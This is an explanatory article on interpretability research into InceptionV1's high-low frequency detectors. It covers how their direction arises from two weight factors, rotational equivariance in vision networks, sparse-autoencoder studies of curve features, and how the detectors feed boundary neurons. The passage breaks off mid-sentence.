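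A larger filter could detect a frequency change from the fine-texture signal alone, by adding it on one side and subtracting it on the other. It could also include the coarse-texture signal with the opposite signs. Vision researchers call subtracting one channel from another opponency, and they disagree about whether human texture vision uses it for orientation. Motoyoshi and Kingdom (2003) concluded that it does. Graham and Wolfson (2004), in *Is there opponent-orientation coding in the second-order channels of pattern vision?*, tested people on checkerboards and stripes made of small vertical and horizontal gratings. Graham's research summary, *Complex (second-order, Non-Fourier) channels*, reports that the results ruled out the opponent designs. Both experiments concern orientation, so they don't settle whether human vision uses opponency for frequency.

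Kingdom and Keeble (2000) found that people detect two overlaid texture patterns more easily when the patterns are made of elements an octave apart in frequency, and called their results incompatible with the filter-rectify-filter models of the time. Researchers can look at the weights in InceptionV1, whereas they have to infer a human observer's internal filters from behaviour.

### Where could the direction come from?

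A neuron that responds most strongly to fine detail on its left and coarse detail on its right is directional. Schubert and colleagues considered two ways this directionality could arise.

In the "Equivariant→Equivariant" hypothesis, the previous layer, conv2d2, already contains oriented high-low frequency detectors, and the detectors in mixed3a inherit their direction. "Equivariant" means that rotating the picture moves the activity from one neuron to its rotated copy. In the extreme case, a mixed3a detector would pass on the output of one conv2d2 neuron. In a more moderate version, small early detectors would feed larger, more refined ones of similar orientation, as they do for curve detectors.

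Under the "Invariant→Equivariant" hypothesis, the previous layer measures only how much fine or coarse texture is present at each position. These measurements are "invariant" because they stay the same when the picture rotates. Detectors in mixed3a become sensitive to direction because their weights add a measurement on one side and subtract it on the other.

The detectors in mixed3a could inherit their direction from conv2d2 or create it through the spatial arrangement of their weights. Both were plausible beforehand, since conv2d2 contains ordinary texture neurons as well as a few that respond to different textures on their two sides. If mixed3a inherits direction, detectors with different directions should draw on different inputs, each matched to the detector's own orientation. If direction comes from spatial arrangement, all the detectors can share the same inputs, and only the positions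 of the positive and negative weights need to differ.

### What the weights show

Schubert's group first looked at mixed3a 110. Most of its strong inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups: neurons that excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and neurons that do the reverse. Inputs to the other high-low frequency detectors divide the same way, with the excitatory and inhibitory regions rotated to match each detector's orientation.

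The two groups contain the same neurons for every detector. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* illustrates this with the weights from eight of these neurons (conv2d2 89, 90, 98, 102, 119, 123, 163 and 188) to three detectors (mixed3a 110, 112 and 136). One group appears to respond to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency ones. Wherever a detector's weights from one group are positive, its weights from the other are negative.

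We would expect this if direction came from spatial arrangement. If the detectors inherited their direction from their inputs, those facing left and right would need different inputs, but they use the same neurons with the signs exchanged. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses this circuit as an example of what is probably the simplest way for a network to produce rotated copies of a feature.

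Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights in each column follow a 1-2-1 pattern, as in the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in brightness. For a vertical edge, the Sobel weights are

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Centre | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The filter subtracts the right side from the left and smooths along the edge, giving the centre row double weight. A high-low frequency detector appears to do much the same to measurements of texture. According to Landy and Graham, Nothdurft similarly suggested in 1985 that human vision might find a border between textures much as it finds an edge in brightness, but using the gradient of a property such as local scale instead of the gradient of brightness.

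### Reducing the weights to two factors

The two groups came from looking at the strongest weights, so it was unclear how well they described the rest. Schubert and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns.

The first step is to arrange the weights in a table, with one row for each of the 192 neurons in conv2d2 and one column for each combination of detector and position. Each detector takes input from a patch of three by three positions, so the table for the six detectors in the published factorisation has 6 × 9 = 54 columns and holds 10,368 weights.

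The method then looks for two patterns that together approximate the table. Writing W(c, d, p) for the weight from neuron c to detector d at position p, we have

W(c, d, p) ≈ h(c) · S_H(d, p) + l(c) · S_L(d, p), with h(c) ≥ 0 and l(c) ≥ 0.

h(c) is how much each neuron contributes to the first pattern, and l(c) is how much it contributes to the second. S_H and S_L are positive where a detector adds the corresponding pattern and negative where it subtracts it. Only h and l have to be non-negative, so the method is called a "one-sided" factorisation. A program starts from a guess and adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce the error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of the formula. The result describes the 10,368 weights with 2 × (192 + 54) = 492 numbers.

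Suppose four neurons have weights of 0.8, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.3 to the left side of a detector, and the same weights with opposite signs to the right side. Because of the sign constraint, the one-sided method needs two patterns to describe these weights. The first contains the neurons with weights 0.8 and 0.4, which are added on the left and subtracted on the right. The second contains the other two neurons, with weights 0.6 and 0.3, which are subtracted on the left and added on the right.

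Without the constraint, a single pattern with weights 0.8, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.3 would reproduce the table exactly, so the constraint is partly why there are two factors instead of one. But it doesn't determine which neurons are grouped together or force the two spatial patterns to be opposites, as they very nearly are in InceptionV1.

Schubert and colleagues named the two groups of weighted neurons the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. They published the five largest neuron weights of each. They also factorised the detectors' connections to conv2d1, one layer further back:

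| Layer | Factor | Five largest neuron weights |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The weights fall off slowly, so no single neuron dominates either factor. In conv2d2, the fifth neuron of the HF-factor still has 59% of the weight of the first, and the fifth neuron of the LF-factor has 77%. One can compare weights within a factor but not between the two, because doubling every h(c) and halving every S_H(d, p) leaves the approximation unchanged. The larger numbers for HF therefore don't mean that fine texture matters more to the detectors.

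### Do the factors measure frequency?

The factorisation uses only weights, so it can group neurons without revealing what they have in common. A factor is a weighted sum of neurons, so feature visualization works on it just as it does on a single neuron. This produced a generic fine texture for the HF-factor and a generic coarse texture for the LF-factor.

These images could still reflect two particular patterns that happen to be fine and coarse. To check, Schubert's group showed the network drawn textures, each with a single frequency, and varied their frequency and orientation. The factors' responses depended on frequency but changed little with orientation. Averaged over all orientations, the HF-factor's response was strongest for high frequencies and the LF-factor's for low ones.

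Independence from orientation is the more important result for choosing between the hypotheses. If either factor had strongly preferred one orientation, it could have passed some of that preference on to the detectors. The small remaining effect of rotation may come partly from the drawings, which consisted of perpendicular cosine waves and so don't look exactly the same after every rotation.

The tuning curves cover one to ten cycles per picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, ten cycles would be only 0.045 cycles per pixel, so "high frequency" on these curves need not mean detail close to the pixel limit. Each curve describes a whole factor, so it doesn't show that all the neurons in the HF-factor prefer the same frequency. A sum of neurons with somewhat different preferences could look equally smooth.

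The HF-factor responds slightly to greens and magentas, so it is not a pure measure of frequency either. Some of its neurons, including conv2d2 123, show the same response, which may have coloured the detectors' synthetic images.

### A toy detector

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an HF unit responds with 0.9 to fine texture and 0.1 to coarse texture, while an LF unit responds with 0.1 to fine and 0.8 to coarse. The detector gives the HF unit a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the LF unit a weight of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. It multiplies each response by its weight, adds the four products, and rectifies the sum.

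| Picture | HF contribution | LF contribution | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine above, coarse below | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −0.45 + 0.45 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

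In the last row, each side of the receptive field is half fine and half coarse, so the two sides cancel. Intermediate orientations give intermediate responses. If the receptive field is round and the weights are constant on each side, turning the border by an angle θ from the preferred direction gives a sum of

R(θ) = 1.5 · (1 − θ/90°), for θ from 0° to 180°.

The response falls to half at 45° and to zero at 90°, and rectification keeps it at zero beyond that. So the toy detector responds only to a limited range of orientations, even though neither of its inputs has an orientation.

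The HF unit alone would distinguish the first two pictures, with sums of 0.8 and −0.8. Adding the LF unit makes the detector less dependent on contrast. Suppose both sides have the same fine texture, but the right side has half the contrast, and suppose this halves the HF and LF responses there to 0.45 and 0.05. With the HF unit alone, the detector outputs 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, more than half of its response to a real change in frequency. With both units, it outputs 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, about a quarter of its response to a real change.

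The toy detector still fires weakly when only the contrast changes, and a real one may too. Measuring how strongly a real one fires would require showing it the same texture on both sides and varying only the contrast.

### Where the two-factor account is weaker

The architecture of InceptionV1 may make the factors look tidier. Between conv2d2 and the detectors, the network first combines the 192 neurons into a smaller number of channels, a step called a bottleneck, and then applies the three-by-three patches. The weights that Schubert's group factorised are the products of these two steps, so they are already sums of a limited number of patterns, each consisting of a set of neuron weights and a spatial layout. This closely resembles the form the factorisation looks for, and Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that it may be part of the reason the factors were so clear. However, they found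 similar factors in networks without the bottleneck, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Multiplying the weights of the two steps also ignores a rectification between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls such products "expanded weights" and recommends using them to skip over bottlenecks, because the compressed channels often respond to several unrelated things and are hard to interpret. But an expanded weight describes the influence one neuron would have on another if everything between them were linear, which may differ from its influence in a particular picture.

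The approximation is rougher for conv2d1, because the calculation also ignores the rectification in conv2d2. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that removing the non-linearities is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour, but they think it gives a reasonable idea of how activity in one layer would affect another. Voss and colleagues found a case one layer further on where it fails. Suppose a later neuron adds the outputs of the toy detector and its mirror image. With rectification, it receives 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 for either arrangement of fine and coarse texture. Without rectification, it receives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so frequency appears to have no effect on it in the expanded weights. The factors for conv2d1 are therefore weaker evidence than those for conv2d2.

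Two factors may also leave out part of the calculation. Voss and colleagues warn that networks have a long tail of small weights and that nobody knows how much of the computation depends on them. They describe the high-low frequency detectors as a prominent case in which a few factors account for the weights of a whole family, but don't report what share of the weights the two factors reproduce. One could test this by replacing the detectors' weights with the two-factor approximation and measuring how much their responses to ordinary photographs change.

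At least one input, conv2d2 181, doesn't clearly belong to either factor. It responds to a contrast between textures and appears to have its own spatial layout, so a mixed3a neuron could inherit a direction from it. If mixed3a 70 did, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the border lies. Instead, they follow the pattern of the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that conv2d2 181 may simply respond more strongly to high-frequency patterns, and that the detector uses it for this reason. The slight bias could reflect a small inherited contribution, but most of the detector's direction still seems to come from where it adds and subtracts the two kinds of texture.

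## Why do the detectors come in rotated copies?

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are roughly rotated copies of one another, because they arrange the same two factors at different angles. InceptionV1 contains many such families. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*.

### What equivariance means

A function f is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set,

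f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The transformation g acts on the picture x on the left side of the equation and on the responses f(x) on the right, and these can be different operations. In a convolutional network, shifting the picture sideways shifts each map of responses with it, apart from complications at the edges and in layers that skip positions. For a family of rotated detectors, rotating the picture moves the activity from one neuron to another. Invariance is the special case in which the responses don't change, so f(g·x) = f(x).

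For example, four copies of the toy detector from the previous section could prefer fine texture on the left, top, right and bottom, each a clockwise quarter turn from the one before. Each copy's response is 1.5 at its preferred angle and falls linearly to zero 90° away.

| Picture | Fine-left detector | Fine-top detector | Fine-right detector | Fine-bottom detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on the left | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
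| Turned clockwise by 30° | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned by 90° | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned by 120° | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turned by 180° | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A quarter turn moves every response one column to the right, and a response in the last column returns to the first. If f(x) = (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄), then f(g·x) = (r₄, r₁, r₂, r₃), which is the equation above with g acting on the right-hand side as a cyclic shift. After four quarter turns, the picture and the responses are back where they started.

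The equation fails for smaller turns. Turning the first picture by 30° changes the responses from (1.5, 0, 0, 0) to (1.0, 0.5, 0, 0), which is not a reordering of the first set. Four detectors are therefore strictly equivariant only under quarter turns. Real families are even less regular, and Olah and colleagues mention some with "holes" where a copy is missing. The fifteen detectors in mixed3a together cover the full circle, but they could do so without being evenly spaced.

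Researchers can test whether neurons are rotated copies by rotating images that excite one of them and seeing whether the others fire in turn. Cammarata's group did this for curve detectors. Schubert's group did the same test for high-low frequency detectors, but only with artificial images, which were rotating two-sided patterns.

The angle at which a family starts to repeat depends on the symmetry of what it detects. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover 180°. Rotating a frequency border by half a turn moves the fine texture to the opposite side, which excites a different detector, so a high-low frequency family needs the full 360°. Some hatched-texture detectors repeat after 90°. With one copy every 45°, a complete family would have eight members for high-low frequency detectors, four for line detectors, and two for these hatched-texture detectors.

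Colour-contrast detectors have a related symmetry. Swapping the hues on their two sides is equivalent to rotating the detector by 180°. Swapping the high and low frequencies in a high-low frequency detector has the same effect.

Copies can also differ in size. InceptionV1 has circle detectors at many scales, with small ones in early layers and larger ones in later layers, where receptive fields are wider. If high-low frequency detectors follow this pattern, their larger copies should appear after mixed3a, for example in mixed4a. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left- and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

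### The matching symmetry in the weights

The responses shift in this orderly way because the weights have the same symmetry. If T turns the whole circuit by some angle, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b. Take the weight from the HF-factor, at the left of the receptive field, to the fine-left detector. A clockwise quarter turn moves this input from the left to the top and replaces the detector with its fine-top copy. The HF-factor itself stays the same because it has almost no preferred orientation. The equation therefore requires the fine-top detector to give the HF-factor the same weight at the top as the fine-left detector gives it on the left. For weights with the 1-2-1 pattern of the Sobel filter, this gives:

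| Row of the patch | HF weights, fine-left detector | HF weights, fine-top detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Middle | 2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0, −1 | −1, −2, −1 |

The low-frequency weights have the opposite signs to the high-frequency weights. A quarter turn maps a three-by-three patch exactly onto itself. A turn of 30° would put most of the weights between grid positions, so a network can only approximate rotational symmetry at such angles.

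Olah and colleagues distinguish circuits by whether their inputs and outputs have an orientation. The high-low circuit is "invariant→equivariant", since only its outputs do.

An "equivariant→invariant" circuit does the reverse. InceptionV1 combines colour-contrast detectors for green and purple into two centre-surround neurons, one for green surrounded by purple and one for purple surrounded by green. At the left edge of a green spot, the colour changes from purple to green going right, and at the top edge it makes the same change going down. A neuron can detect the spot by adding the outputs of the contrast detectors that match the direction of change at each edge. When the picture rotates around the centre of the spot, different contrast detectors become active, but their total activity stays about the same.

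The weights of this circuit are the transpose of those in the high-low circuit. If we write the high-low circuit as a table with a row for each factor and a column for each detector, transposing it swaps the two, so the oriented neurons become the inputs and the unoriented ones the outputs. Adding the responses of oriented neurons can remove the orientation. The responses of the four toy detectors, for example, add up to 1.5 at every angle, so a neuron that added them would signal a change in frequency but not its direction.

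Networks sometimes use the two types one after the other. InceptionV1 first combines a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor into oriented detectors with colour on one side only. It then combines these into neurons that respond to black and white in the centre and colour around it, or the reverse.

In an "equivariant→equivariant" circuit, both the inputs and the outputs have an orientation, so the weights depend on the angle between them. For four orientations numbered 0 to 3, the strength of the weight from input j to output i has the form

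Wᵢⱼ = w((i − j) mod 4).

A table of such weights is called circulant, because each row is the row above shifted by one place. The spatial layout of the weights also rotates. Early curve detectors connect to later ones in roughly this way. Those with the same orientation as a later detector excite it, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it, in both cases along the tangent of the curve. Colour-sensitive neurons are arranged similarly around the colour wheel. A neuron in one layer excites neurons for the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has weights near zero to those for very different hues.

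The symmetry makes a network easier to study, since someone who understands one detector largely understands its copies. It also lets researchers test a description of a family by building the family from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a network by hand from the ideas they had found in InceptionV1's weights. Its curve neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The high-low circuit looks simple enough for the same test. Researchers could rotate a single two-factor template to fifteen angles and compare its responses with those of the trained detectors. Differences would reveal detectors with exceptions in their wiring. Olah and colleagues warn that describing detectors as copies can hide such exceptions.

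### Learned and built-in symmetry

Convolution builds one symmetry, translation, into a network before training. In a fully connected network, where every neuron has its own weight for every pixel, training on pictures produces copies of the same Gabor filters at different positions. A convolutional network doesn't need these copies because it shares its weights across positions. In the notation above, convolution enforces W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) whenever T is a shift.

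InceptionV1 doesn't enforce the equation for rotations, so it has to learn the weights of each rotated copy separately. Each high-low frequency detector has 192 × 9 = 1,728 expanded weights from conv2d2, and fifteen detectors have 25,920. A network with built-in rotation symmetry could store one set and generate the others by rotating it. Engineers have built such networks with group convolution, which extends weight sharing from shifts to other transformations. The repeated filters in the first layers of ordinary networks helped inspire this work. In 2011 Bergstra, Courville and Bengio published a model that replaced a large collection of filters with shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of a single Gabor filter.

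Olah and colleagues used a network of this kind to check their catalogue of neurons. They trained a model roughly based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, one every 22.5°, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If the rotated families in InceptionV1 were real, the new network should learn similar ones. In its mixed3b layer, they found counterparts of the curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (which respond to sharp curves that stick out) and oriented fur detectors (which respond to fur parting in a particular way).

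The experiment tested which features a network would learn when it had to learn them at 16 angles. Because this design guaranteed rotated copies, it couldn't show that they form by themselves. The network had "abysmal test accuracy", which the group attributed to having made no effort to tune it, and a well-tuned network might learn different features. The published comparison covers only mixed3b, so it is evidence that several rotated families are real but gives no result for high-low frequency detectors, which are one layer earlier in InceptionV1.

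### How much rotation symmetry do ordinary networks learn?

Finding families by eye takes a lot of work and invites wishful matching. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced it with an automatic score. For a channel c and a rotation g, the score is

E(c, g) = max over c′ of S( f(g·x)_c , g·[f(x)_c′] ).

In words, one rotates the picture, records channel c's response map, and searches the layer for the channel whose map for the original picture, once rotated, matches it best. S measures the match as the correlation between the two maps. If c is the fine-top detector and g is a clockwise quarter turn, the best match should be the fine-left detector. Earlier studies used cosine similarity, which depends on a layer's average activity. In a test on a trained network, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation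 of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for scores based on S.

Bruintjes and colleagues applied the score to six trained ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional. The early and middle parts of the networks were more equivariant than invariant to rotation, as one would expect if they contained rotated copies instead of rotationally symmetric filters. Before the final layers, the convolutional networks also scored higher than the other two.

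Part of the gap between equivariance and invariance comes from how the scores are defined. The invariance score compares a channel only with itself, while the equivariance score takes the best match among all the channels in the layer, including some that match by chance. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how large this effect is. The equivariance score also covers only rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°, because other angles don't map the pixel grid onto itself, so it doesn't show whether a family has copies at angles in between.

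In a smaller experiment, the same group trained three versions of a seven-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits: one on upright digits, one on randomly rotated digits with their usual labels, and one on randomly rotated digits with labels that also gave the angle. The early and middle layers learned similar amounts of rotation equivariance in all three. Rotated copies in early layers therefore don't depend on seeing whole objects at different angles, probably because early neurons respond only to small patches and even upright digits contain strokes in many directions. The same could hold for frequency borders, since the outline of an upright, textured object against a smooth background also runs in many directions.

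Having many rotated copies in the early layers doesn't make a classifier's answers stable under rotation. Of the six networks Bruintjes and colleagues tested, Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, was one of the two with the most rotation equivariance before the final layers and the least in the final output. They also found little correlation between accuracy and equivariance in the intermediate layers, although six networks are too few to rule out a connection.

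Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, studied the stability of the output in 410 classifiers. Their measure turns the picture by a very small angle t, turns the output back if it has a spatial layout, and calculates how fast the result changes:

L f(x) = d/dt [ g(t)⁻¹ · f(g(t)·x) ] at t = 0.

The equivariance error is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. Class scores have no spatial layout, so for them the error measures how much the scores change when the picture is turned slightly. More accurate classifiers had smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shearing, and at the same accuracy, convolutional networks did no better than vision transformers. The errors were larger on pictures unlike the training data, such as medical images.

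Gruver and colleagues trace much of the error to aliasing. Rectification adds higher frequencies. Those too high for the grid of positions to represent appear as false coarse patterns, which don't move correctly when the image rotates.

These results don't conflict with those of Bruintjes's group, because the two measures treat rotated copies differently. The published code for the Lie derivative rotates a layer's maps back but leaves the order of the channels unchanged. It would therefore count a shift of activity from the fine-left to the fine-top detector as an error, while Bruintjes's score would count it as equivariance. The study of 410 classifiers provides strong evidence about how stable their answers are, but little evidence about families of neurons.

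Ordinary networks can perform as well as networks with built-in symmetry when they have enough varied training data. After additional training on digits at all angles, a vision transformer misclassified 1.14% of test digits, while six networks designed for rotation had error rates from 0.68% to 2.28%. But this doesn't show that the transformer learned rotation as a general rule, since it saw every digit at all angles during training.

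Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this by training networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, leaving out the upright examples of one digit. A network that had learned from the other nine digits that rotation doesn't change a digit's identity should recognise the missing examples. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on them than on ordinary test digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

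Their explanation uses the fact that training an extremely wide network is mathematically equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to each training picture. Suppose the training data contain one object at N evenly spaced angles. The similarity of two views depends only on the angle between them, so the table of similarities is

Kᵢⱼ = c₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ ₘₒ𝒹 ₙ,

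where c lists the similarity for each difference in angle. This table is circulant, like the weights between two layers of curve detectors. A Fourier transform breaks it into independent components, which lets Perin and Deny express the prediction error in terms of two quantities. One is how different the classes are from each other, and the other is how densely the views of each object are spaced. The network recognises a missing view if the neighbouring views of the same object are more similar to it than the views of other objects are. Nothing in the calculation carries over what the network learned about rotating the other digits.

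The theory holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks, though it also predicted the behaviour of the ordinary networks in the experiment. It concerns class labels, not individual neurons. Still, it suggests that InceptionV1 probably doesn't learn one high-low frequency detector and then generalise it to other angles. The network could learn each detector from borders near its own angle and arrive at matching weights because the same solution works at every angle. If so, a network trained on pictures without frequency borders near one angle should lack detectors for that angle.

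### Separate neurons or one continuous feature?

The count of fifteen detectors may be partly arbitrary, because it treats each neuron as a separate feature. In the toy family, let x be the weighted sum of the fine-left detector before rectification and y that of the fine-top detector. The sums for the fine-right and fine-bottom detectors are −x and −y, so two numbers determine all four responses. As the border turns, the point (x, y) moves around the closed loop |x| + |y| = 1.5, and its position gives the border's exact angle. At x = 1.0 and y = 0.5, for example, the border has turned by 30°, although no detector's response peaks at that angle. Detectors for other directions in the same plane would add no information, so the circuit can be described either as four detectors or as one continuous feature.

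Researchers have examined this question in InceptionV1 mainly for curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to express a layer's activity x at one position as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of neurons and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present. Training favours solutions in which only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero at a time. In mixed3a and mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many directions as there were neurons to describe. Some of the resulting features closely matched known curve detectors in mixed3b, while others responded to curves at angles for which no single neuron exists.

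The method also split neurons that respond to several things into separate features. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder expressed it mainly as two single-curve features and one double-curve feature, and the double-curve feature became weaker when Gorton increased the pressure towards sparsity. This suggests that the double-curve feature was an artifact of the method and not something the network represents as a unit. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

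Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and does not claim that its examples show a general trend. To save computation, the main experiments covered only one of the parallel branches in each mixed layer. Later tests on the whole of mixed3b showed that no feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had studied there. The features she found remain valid, but she may have missed others.

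Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the additional curve detectors are pieces of a single feature. A sparse autoencoder can represent only fixed directions, so if activity moves along a curved path, it has to cover the path with many of them. Their alternative groups directions into blocks:

x ≈ Σ z_g · D_g,

where D_g contains several directions and z_g has one number for each. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but within an active block the numbers can take any values. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can show which version of the feature is present, such as the orientation of a curve.

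Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, including circles and spheres. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a single sparse autoencoder feature recovered about 53%. In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves at every orientation and reproduced the whole family.

The group then turned a drawn curve through 360° and split the block's activity into harmonics. The first harmonic, which completes one cycle per full turn, accounted for 59% of the variance. The second and third, which complete two and three cycles, accounted for 18% and 12%. An activity pattern that followed a plain circle would have only the first harmonic. To check that the others weren't noise, the group fed the block an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic plus random noise of matching strength. In that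 test, the second and third harmonics accounted for about 0.04% each.

This rules out noise, but separate neurons with narrow tuning curves would also produce higher harmonics. The toy detector responds to only half of all angles, and its tuning curve has about 79% of its variance in the first harmonic, 20% in the second and 1% in the third. A family of such detectors has the same proportions. The harmonics therefore describe the shape of the path the activity follows, but they don't show that the path is more fundamental than the neurons.

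The size of the block leaves the same doubt. It had 16 dimensions, enough to give each of the ten curve detectors in Olah and colleagues' example its own direction. But each harmonic occupies at most two dimensions, so the first three, which account for 89% of the variance, occupy no more than six, fewer than ten unrelated detectors would need. The analysis of InceptionV1 doesn't test whether later layers use the orientation as a continuous quantity, since the group's experiments that altered activity within a block were on SDXL, a program that generates images.

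Fel and colleagues also suggest that the second harmonic explains why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180°. The article they cite describes this repetition in "some" rotated families, without identifying them as curve detectors, and attributes it to the symmetry of what the neurons detect. A curve that bends upwards bends downwards after half a turn, so a family of ordinary curve detectors should repeat only after 360°.

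Neither study reports results for high-low frequency detectors, so the evidence for missing copies and for a single continuous feature concerns curves only. High-low frequency detectors would be a good next case because their inputs are simpler. Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3a covered the branch with three-by-three patches, where these detectors receive their input from the two factors. Running the rotating two-sided patterns through that autoencoder could reveal detectors at angles that the fifteen neurons cover poorly. Fitting a block to the same activity would let researchers compare the harmonics. The first harmonic changes sign when the fine and coarse sides swap, so it carries the border's polarity, while the second stays the same after half a turn, so it would give the border's orientation regardless of which side is fine.

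## What does the network use frequency information for?

In InceptionV1, the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a feed mainly into the boundary detectors in the next layer, mixed3b. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Schubert's group, traces these connections by examining the weights between the two layers.

### Where the weights lead

The group ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from the detectors. For a neuron u, this is

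N(u) = √( Σ W(d, u, p)² ), summed over all detectors d and positions p,

where W(d, u, p) is the weight from detector d to neuron u at position p. Eight of the 20 neurons with the largest values take part in some form of boundary detection. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that the detectors strongly inhibit ranks as high as one that they strongly excite. The count would mean more beside the share of boundary detectors among all 480 neurons in mixed3b, which the article doesn't give.

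The neuron mixed3b 345 responds to vertical boundaries. Along a vertical line, it has positive weights from detectors that respond to a frequency change across the line, and these weights are similar whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Its response therefore reflects the strength of the frequency change but not its direction, much as a complex Gabor largely ignores which side of an edge is dark. This suits a boundary detector because the finer texture can belong to the object, as with a feathered bird in front of a smooth sky, or to the background, as with a smooth mug in front of a brick wall.

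Edges, colour contrasts and line ends also excite mixed3b 345. Line ends are a useful cue because lines in the background stop at the outline of an object in front of them. To use invented numbers, suppose a neuron adds 1 for an edge, 1 for a colour contrast and 1 for a frequency change, then subtracts 0.5 and rectifies. It outputs 1.5 for a smooth red ball in front of a smooth blue wall, where the frequency doesn't change, and 2.5 for a hummingbird in front of a blurred background, where all three cues are present. It outputs 0.5 for fine grey checks next to plain grey of the same average brightness, where only the frequency changes. No single cue is necessary, but each makes the response stronger.

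Frequency changes can also inhibit a boundary neuron. Mixed3b 314, which Schubert's group calls a double boundary detector, has positive weights for frequency changes at some angles and positions and negative weights for others. The group interprets the negative weights as marking places where a surface has to continue. For example, vertical frequency changes at the sides of a tree trunk could excite a neuron that detects trunks, while a horizontal change between them could inhibit it, since that would cut the trunk in two. However, the absence of inhibition is weak evidence of a continuous surface, because two smooth books lying edge to edge produce no frequency change either.

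The group found similar wiring in the boundary detectors mixed3b 376, 368 and 151. When it sorted the high-low frequency detectors by orientation, ignoring polarity, the weights within each set were very similar.

The detectors also contribute to other kinds of neurons. Mixed3b 276 responds to one texture surrounded by another, and also relies heavily on earlier centre-surround and texture neurons. Mixed3b 365 responds to an hourglass shape. Other neurons that receive input from the detectors respond to bumps, divots, lines and curves. Frequency changes also influence neurons for more complex shapes in mixed4a and later layers, through the boundary detectors. Mixed4a also contains larger high-low frequency detectors, so the network still represents frequency changes separately after it has begun to detect boundaries.

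### What would happen without the detectors?

Schubert's group examined the weights but didn't remove any neurons to see what changed. A weight shows how much one neuron could affect another, but the actual effect also depends on how often and how strongly the first neuron fires. A detector with a large weight may therefore contribute little if it rarely fires. Removing a detector that contributes a lot may still make little difference if edges and colour contrasts usually mark the same boundary.

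An ablation experiment would test how much InceptionV1's boundary detection, and its accuracy in naming objects, depend on the high-low frequency detectors. Researchers would set the detectors' outputs to zero, or to their average values, and run the network again. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, developed a method that could help. It removes as much of a network as possible while preserving the responses of one chosen neuron. The units it removes are kernels, the small patches of weights that connect one neuron to another. One of the scores for deciding which kernels to keep is

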